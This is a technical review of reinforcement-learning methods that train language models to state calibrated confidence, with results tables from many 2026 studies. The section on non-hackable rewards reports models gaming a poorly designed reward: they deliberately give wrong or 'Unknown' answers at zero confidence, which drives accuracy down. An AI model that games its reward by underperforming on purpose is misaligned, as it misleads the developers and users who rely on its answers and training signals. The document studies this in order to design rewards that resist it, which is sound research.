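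Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. (This is Chee Heng Tan, while *BaseCal* is by a different Tan.) They let the reward be any pair of smooth functions of the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call a pair "non-hackable" if it has three properties:

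- A right answer earns more at higher confidence, and a wrong answer earns less.
- The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right.
- The expected reward for an honest report rises with that probability, so it pays to give the best answer available.

They prove that a pair has these properties if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c),

where h(c) is negative for every c between 0 and 1, and f is at least as large as g when c approaches 0. If h is zero in places, a weaker version holds, in which cheating never pays but honesty may not pay either. The ordinary reward for correctness is of this kind.

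The first condition makes honesty optimal. When the true probability is p, the slope of the expected reward is p × f′(c) + (1 − p) × g′(c), which equals h(c) × (c − p) under this condition. The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected reward peaks at c = p.

The second condition ensures that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. The expected reward for an honest report rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so the model gains from better answers as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence.

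RLCR only just passes, since its h is −2 everywhere and f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubled the weight of the Brier term to improve calibration, a right answer with zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one 0. The model would then earn more by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence whenever its chance of being right was below one half. The logarithmic score fails at any weight unless the developer restricts the range of confidences. If confidences are kept between 1/203 and 202/203, any weight up to about 0.19 is safe.

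Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Non-hackable? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Weakly | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
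| Brier score only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. Some of the model's responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Models don't always learn to cheat in training, even when the theory predicts that cheating would earn a higher reward. On hard problems from the Big-Math collection, the model was right only about 32% of the time, so the double Brier score should have led it to give up, but its accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath-103K, a set of more difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. Tan and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

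A reward can meet all the conditions for being non-hackable and still lower accuracy. One such reward gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, although it did little harm on the other datasets. Non-hackable rewards differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more, and the models' remaining errors were generally of the kind penalized less. A developer could therefore choose a reward according to which error does more harm.

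### Using the stated number to abstain

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this directly. For each training question, they drew a random threshold, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, hardly responded to the threshold. It even abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

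They had more success when the model stated a confidence p and a simple rule made it abstain whenever p was below a threshold t. They averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the average finite, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged.

Suppose the answer is right. At thresholds below p, the rule gives the answer and earns 1, which contributes p to the total. At thresholds above p, it abstains and earns 2t − 1, which contributes p − p² when integrated over that range. The sum is 2p − p², or 1 − (1 − p)². For a wrong answer, the same calculation gives −p². These are the rewards of RLCR. More generally, Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is equivalent to a weighted average over thresholds, apart from constants added to f and g.

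Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Compared with an ordinary correctness reward, the averaged reward raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.5% and AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90, and lowered SmoothECE from 0.560 to 0.177. Changing t changes only the rule, so the model can serve users with different tolerance for error without further training.

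The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the end of a response was even better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with a SmoothECE of 0.061. On trivia questions, however, it was less well calibrated than the stated confidence.

A single confidence score for a long solution doesn't show which step is doubtful. Wu and colleagues therefore had the model divide its final solution into steps and state a confidence for each. They propose highlighting doubtful steps rather than replacing them with "I don't know", which would break the argument. Because only the final answer can be checked automatically, the reward has to combine the step confidences into one.

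They compared multiplying the confidences for each step with taking the lowest one. Ten confidences of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though every step is overconfident. If the reward uses the lowest confidence instead, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of about 0.11 to get the same result. Measured against GPT-5's judgments of whether each step was correct, AUROC rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the lowest confidence, while SmoothECE fell from 0.456 to 0.311 and 0.258, respectively.

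### New tasks and larger models

On tasks unlike those used in training, these methods generally improve calibration but leave large errors. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. The ECE of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model, trained on trivia, fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Wu and colleagues' model, trained on mathematics, had a SmoothECE of 0.459 on the trivia questions in SimpleQA, down from 0.821. It answered 5.8% of them correctly, so its average confidence was still around 50%. In all these tests, the models became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even where they misjudged how often they would be right.

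One cause may be the narrow range of numbers models write before training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that fewer than 5% of the confidences three open models stated on mathematics problems were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the outputs a model produces, and the push toward any number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. A model that states 0.3 once in a hundred responses therefore learns very slowly to state it more often, even on questions where 0.3 would be correct.

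The paper shows this happening with RLCR. During training on mathematics, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted its stated confidence among a few high values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had more success with the same model on HotpotQA and other tasks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.71 with RLCR, compared with 0.62 with RLVR. But its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older Qwen2.5-7B.

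The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 40% were right, the target is 0.7 for the right responses and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The targets for all 50 responses still average 0.4, the share that were right. The model trains on equal numbers of responses at each target value, but learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones. On 16 sets of questions, CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

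Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, instead ask the model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, so they reward it for stating a number close to the share of its sampled responses that are right. After answering, it can also judge the particular solution, so they reward it for stating a number close to 1 if that solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 12 of 16 responses are right, the first target is 0.75 for all 16.

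They tested models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, whereas most of these studies used only small models. On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best method that asks the model for one number. Their method also gave the larger model the lowest ECE of the methods compared, although it did not lead on every measure. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report better calibration with similar or higher accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their target combines the group's success rate with the correctness of the single response, and they apply the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

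### Stated confidence in leading models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers publish little about the calibration of their leading models. In an outside comparison, Wu and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 to state their confidence in each answer. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The last column shows how often a model would answer when right or abstain when wrong if it abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5.

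| Model | Accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC | Right to answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.56 | 54.7% |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.66 | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.84 | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.78 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.70 | 54.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but its stated confidence was the least useful. Its calibration error almost equals its error rate, so it must have stated a confidence near 100% for nearly every answer. GPT-5 answered fewer questions correctly, but its confidence was a much better guide to which answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly well calibrated, but 69.2% of its answers were wrong, so it would have made slightly more correct decisions by always abstaining.

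Wu and colleagues describe their small model's calibration error here as comparable to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the figures support this only for Gemini. The small model does better on BeyondAIME, where its AUROC was 0.90, well above GPT-5's 0.71. However, GPT-5 had a slightly lower SmoothECE (0.160) and solved 68.0% of the problems, compared with the small model's 39.5%. BeyondAIME resembles the small model's training data, and the larger models had no training specific to this test.

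These models are no longer the newest, and stated confidence is only one predictor of whether a model will abstain. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 still guessed too often when the penalty for errors was high.

### Matching the model's own answers

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without matching how consistently it answers. For example, a model might give the same answer in 95 of 100 samples but state 70% confidence. If answers like this are right 70% of the time, the stated confidence is accurate even though it is lower than the 95% consistency.

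As a partial check, Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the confidence the model stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. After RLCR, the totals on HotpotQA were close to 1. On new tasks they were often higher, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other, but the totals were still closer to 1 than after RLVR.

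In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to state confidence that matches their internal confidence. Their method, RLMF, has the model state a confidence for every sentence, then estimates its internal confidence in that sentence from how consistently other sampled responses support it. The main part of the reward depends on how closely the two agree, and smaller parts reward correct answers, calibration against the facts and proper formatting.

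RLMF also asks the model to predict what share of its sentences have a stated confidence close to the internal one. If a response agrees better than average, the method multiplies the extra reward for agreement by

2 − (predicted share − actual share)².

A response in which 80% of the sentences agree gets a factor of 2 if the model predicted 80%, and 1.75 if it predicted 30%. So accurate self-assessment strengthens the training signal from good responses, but can't make up for poor agreement.

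Liu and colleagues trained several models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, averaged across the range of internal confidence. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The same reinforcement learning without the self-assessment factor gave 0.77 for Llama but only 0.51 for Qwen, so the factor seems to matter much more for Qwen.

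A model's stated confidence can move closer to its internal confidence while its calibration against the facts gets worse. For Llama, the Brier score of the internal confidence was 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.26 with RLMF (lower is better). If a model repeats the same mistake in nearly every sample, a stated confidence of 95% accurately describes its behavior but misleads the user about whether the answer is correct.

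Percentages after every sentence would make a long answer hard to read, so Liu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the responses with phrases that express the same degrees of uncertainty. Agreement stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred the wording to that of an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness. On the agreement measure, the wording of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, even with prompts designed to help. GPT-5's numerical confidence was the best calibrated in the SimpleQA comparison, so a model can state reasonable percentages and still use wording that doesn't reflect its uncertainty.

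All these scores use consistency among samples as the measure of a model's internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to measure internal confidence in the steps of a chain of thought: resampling each step, using token probabilities, and combining token probabilities with the network's internal activity. On difficult expert questions, the average confidence of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was 0.70 by resampling, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.82 by the combined method. The wording of the steps conveyed a confidence of 0.55, and 11% of the final answers were right.

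A step can be sound even if the final answer is wrong, so the gap between these confidences and the accuracy is not in itself a calibration error. A more basic problem is that the three measures disagree, so the same wording can look overconfident by one and underconfident by another. Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence, and that prompts that had helped ordinary chatbots mostly failed with reasoning models.

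## Keeping a model's answer probabilities calibrated during reinforcement learning

Training a model to state its confidence as an accurate percentage does not necessarily calibrate the probabilities with which it generates its answers. Those probabilities matter to anyone who estimates the model's confidence from its token probabilities or from how often its sampled answers agree. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to push them toward 0 or 1.

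### Why a reward for correctness sharpens the distribution

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a large group apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model always answers A, its average reward is 0.6. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its probabilities are calibrated, but its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reward therefore favors certainty about A over calibrated probabilities.

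Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, isolates the part of the reward that causes this. If q(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and a* is the right answer, then

q(a*) = ½ × [2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ × Σ q(a)².

The left side is the expected reward on one question. The bracketed expression is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, so it is strictly proper. The sum at the end is the probability that two independent samples agree, whether or not they are right. When the model in the example switches from calibrated answers to always answering A, the average Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.20, but the probability of agreement rises from 0.52 to 1, so half their sum rises from 0.52 to 0.6.

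Subtracting the answer's own probability from its reward removes the incentive to agree. For the calibrated model, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for A and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for B, so training favors neither answer. If the model gave A 90% of the time, the average reward would be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for B, and training would shift probability back to B. *SanSi* (2026) uses this reward for a model that chooses among given options. In three runs, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, with similar accuracy.

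A model that reasons before answering can't easily compute an answer's total probability, because many chains of thought lead to the same answer. Fan estimates this probability from the other samples for the same question. The method omits the agreement term for most of training and restores it near the end to improve single answers. In a simulation, the method raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 samples from 86.6% to 97.8%, but no experiment with it used a real language model.

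Rewarding correctness doesn't always produce a single response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any mixture of right responses earns the full reward, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* goes too far in arguing that, without an explicit incentive for variety, the best policy gives all its probability to one right response. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) finds that training with correct labels moves probability selectively toward right answers, whereas rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer makes its answers collapse. Sharpening does the most harm where a model can't yet distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

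### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks that end in a one-token decision. The model either chose a letter in a commonsense test or labeled a message as safe or unsafe. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to that token.

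They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of each task, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning. They then tested each model on the same dataset and on another of the same kind. The table averages their results over the three sizes and both tasks. Its last row shows their own method, described below.

| Training | Accuracy, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | Accuracy, new dataset | ECE, new dataset |
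|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| SFT | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| RLVR | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| RLVR with decision-token loss | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

RLVR gave higher accuracy than SFT but left the models extremely overconfident. On the training datasets, their ECE was only slightly below their error rate of 15.9%, because they gave nearly every decision a probability close to 1. The original models did the same, so ECE fell during RLVR mainly because accuracy rose.

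The comparison also confounds the training method with the use of reasoning. The RLVR models reasoned before deciding, while the SFT models decided immediately because their training data contained no reasoning to imitate. The better calibration of SFT may therefore come partly from skipping the reasoning.

The next experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that reasoning does matter. They sampled 64 responses per question from the original models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decisions, depending on the model and task, had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

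They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the decision token only reflects a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability shows how clearly the text supports an option, but gives little information about whether that option is right.

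Suppose 60 of 100 sampled chains of thought conclude that the answer is B and 40 conclude C. After each chain, the final letter may have a probability of 0.99, even though the model answers B only 60% of the time. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, so it can be measured by sampling many chains but not by reading the token probability after one.

Yaldiz and colleagues also argue that RLVR would undo the calibration of a decision token. If the right option had a probability of 0.7, every rewarded response would push that probability higher. They did not test this, but the reasoning is the same as in the example with answers A and B.

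### Training the decision token separately

Their remedy leaves the reward for the reasoning unchanged and gives the decision token its own loss:

total loss = GRPO loss on the other tokens + λ × cross-entropy on the decision token.

The target gives the decision a probability of 1 if it is right and divides the probability equally among the options if it is wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues chose equal shares because a lower target for the wrong decision could make another option the most likely, and the final decision would then contradict the reasoning. They set λ to 0.001.

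This loss reduced ECE by 3 to 8.4 points compared with ordinary RLVR in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, though the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on the commonsense questions. On new datasets, models trained this way were about as well calibrated as models trained with SFT and four points more accurate.

However, the targets don't lead to full calibration. Suppose there are two options, and the model is right 70% of the time after a certain kind of reasoning. The target for the chosen option is 1 in 70% of cases and 0.5 in the other 30%, which averages 0.85. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's confidence equals the average target, so a model that minimized this loss perfectly would have a confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.7. With five options, it would be 0.76.

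Correcting confidences after training with isotonic regression reduced ECE further. This method fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy on held-out examples. On the safety dataset used in training, it lowered the average ECE of the ordinary RLVR models from 0.113 to 0.046, below the 0.076 from the new loss alone. Using both gave an ECE of 0.033. But if almost all confidences are near 1, the correction can make confidence match average accuracy without separating right decisions from wrong ones.

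### Rewarding a margin during reasoning

If the last token carries little information about correctness, the network's internal state during reasoning may carry more. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Liaoyaqi Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses that state in a method called reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM). RLCM gets its confidence estimate from a probe, a small added network that reads the language model's internal vector, rather than from a written number or an answer probability.

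Training has four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the program cuts it at several points.
2. At each cut b, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer four times. The share of right answers is Y_b.
3. The probe predicts this share from the model's internal vector at the cut. Its prediction, C_b, is the confidence. The probe trains on log loss, and this loss doesn't change the language model.
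4. The language model receives a reward for its final answer plus a margin reward for the whole chain.

The margin reward is

average C_b where Y_b ≥ ½ − average C_b where Y_b < ½,

and an average over no cuts counts as zero. The total reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin. Suppose a chain has four cuts at which 0, 1, 3 and 4 of the forced answers are right, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The margin is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, so it adds 0.04 to the reward.

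On its own, the margin would favor confidences of 0 or 1, as other linear rewards do. Log loss trains the probe's predictions to match actual frequencies, while the margin encourages the language model to produce internal states that the probe can distinguish.

Wang and colleagues used mainly mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averages over five mathematics tests. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' method, which rewards a model for accurate written confidence.

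| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, GPQA | ECE, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 44.8% | 0.177 |
| RLVR | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 47.6% | 0.110 |
| RLCR | Written number | 61.0% | 0.189 | 37.6% | 0.562 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 47.9% | 0.102 |

RLCM kept nearly all of the accuracy gain from RLVR and had the lowest average ECE. On AMC, a set of competition problems, however, its ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.045 for RLVR. On MATH-500, a standard test of competition-style problems, the RLVR model's ECE of 0.203 came entirely from underconfidence.

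Part of RLCM's advantage may come from its probe rather than its reward. The RLCM probe trained alongside the language model for 600 steps, while the probe for the RLVR model trained afterward on about 10,000 cut points from 80 problems. Comparing different rewards with the same kind of probe is more informative. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, a Brier penalty on the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.317. Applying the penalty at intermediate cut points gave 0.171, and the margin reward gave 0.123. Accuracy was between 35.0% and 36.6% in all three.

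Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin interferes less with learning to answer because it doesn't require a particular confidence at each point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a mathematical reason for such interference. If a model is overconfident and its right responses tend to have higher confidence, a change that improves accuracy also raises average confidence, moving it further from the accuracy it should match.

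### Rewarding agreement among right answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, return to the distribution of the answers themselves. Their method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each question. Another language model judges which answers are right and which pairs have the same meaning. If p̂ is the share of the other seven samples that agree with an answer, its reward is

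1 + λp̂ for a right answer, and λ(1 − p̂) for a wrong one.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three make the same mistake and one makes a different mistake. With λ = 1, each right answer gets a reward of 1 + 3/7 = 1.43, each repeated mistake gets 5/7 = 0.71, and the isolated mistake gets 1. RLVR would give all four wrong answers zero. Because CSR rewards a repeated mistake less than an isolated one, agreement between answers becomes a better sign of correctness.

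The reward for correctness is essential here too. When Yu and colleagues removed it, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Without this reward, an isolated right answer among seven different wrong ones would earn nothing, while each wrong answer would earn the maximum. With it, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ. Yu and colleagues therefore start λ at 0.8, when isolated right answers are common, and later raise it to 1.2. Any right answer still isolated late in training, however, earns less than the wrong ones.

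CSR is not a proper scoring rule for the answer distribution. Consider again a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. If an answer has probability a and is right for a share π of the questions, its expected reward at λ = 1 is

1 + a(2π − 1).

An isolated wrong answer earns a reward of 1. The reward therefore favors giving the common answer when that answer is right more than half the time, and scattering guesses otherwise. In the example with A and B, the best policy is still to answer A every time. CSR pushes confidence toward the extremes, which may improve discrimination more reliably than calibration.

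To measure confidence after training, Yu and colleagues sample 16 answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, known as semantic entropy. The confidence is e^(−entropy), which is 0.51 when the answers split 60–40 between two meanings. If a calibrated model has this split, a randomly sampled answer has a 0.52 chance of being right, and the most common answer has a 0.6 chance. The measure therefore suits a single sampled answer better than the most common one.

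They trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA and three other datasets, without giving the model any reference text. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC in the table are averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, CSR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 43.0% | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 32.9% | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
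| Mistral-7B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.9% | 40.5% | 0.277 | 0.149 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

CSR improved both calibration and discrimination for every model. Four other ways of computing confidence from the samples gave similar results for the three smaller models, so the improvement doesn't depend on semantic entropy. CSR also had a lower average ECE than RLCR, but Yu and colleagues trained RLCR on questions with reference paragraphs and then tested it without them, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

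CSR improved calibration much less when the model could look up the answer in the prompt. With the HotpotQA paragraphs included, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.075 before training, 0.071 after RLVR and 0.059 after CSR. Accuracy was 77.7% with RLVR and 76.9% with CSR. The main tests therefore show how much CSR can help a model that often has to guess from memory.

### Samples, judging and accuracy

Most of RLCM's extra computation happens during training. It samples six responses per question, as RLVR does in the same experiments, but also needs four short answers at every cut. After training, it needs only one response and a run of the small probe to produce a confidence estimate. The decision-token loss requires even less computation because it needs no additional samples in training or use.

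CSR uses the eight answers that RLVR would sample anyway, but judging them takes up to 36 calls to another model per question. These calls took about a third of the time in one training run. Measuring confidence after training takes 16 answers and 120 pairwise comparisons per question. Eight answers may be enough, since AUROC on HotpotQA was about 0.90 with 8, 16 or 32 samples. For short answers, a simple measure of word overlap can replace the judge in pairwise comparisons. This replacement changed average ECE by less than 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

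RLCM was 0.3 points less accurate than RLVR on mathematics. CSR reduced accuracy by up to 1.9 points on average across its four datasets, and by 3.8 points for Llama on HotpotQA. The original range of λ also reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, so Yu and colleagues used 0.5 to 0.7 for that model. The methods were tested on different questions, so these figures don't establish which would reduce accuracy less on the same task.

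### Combining answers by voting

A calibrated model can be less accurate than a sharpened one on single answers but equally accurate when many samples are put to a vote. In the example with A and B, one random answer from the calibrated model is right 52% of the time. A vote among many samples would almost always choose A, which is right 60% of the time, the same as the sharpened model. The calibrated model also still produces B, so a program that can check answers may find the right one on the other 40% of questions.

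Fan found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO for 150 steps and tested on MATH-500. Single-answer accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, but the accuracy of a 16-answer vote at temperature 0.6 fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. The share of problems with at least one right answer among the 16 stayed at 83.6%. On a harder set of competition problems, that share fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

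Changing the probabilities doesn't affect the result of a large plain vote unless it changes which answer is most common. A vote weighted by confidence can gain more. Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of vote across their tests:

| Training | One answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |

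Weighting added 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for RLVR, but lowered RLCR's score by 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RLCR's written confidences, which were concentrated on a few values. Damani and colleagues had found that weighting helped RLCR, so the benefit may depend on the model and the task.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Low ECE doesn't guarantee this. If a model has a confidence of 0.6 in every answer to one question and 0.8 in every answer to another, it may be perfectly calibrated, but the weights will never change the result of a vote.

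Yu and colleagues tested whether confidence helps a model decide when to abstain, but not whether it improves voting. CSR could still improve voting by making the model repeat the same wrong answer less often, which would let a correct answer win with a small share of the samples. That share would understate how often such winning answers are correct, as it does for some chains of thought, so a developer would have to calibrate confidence in the winning answer separately.
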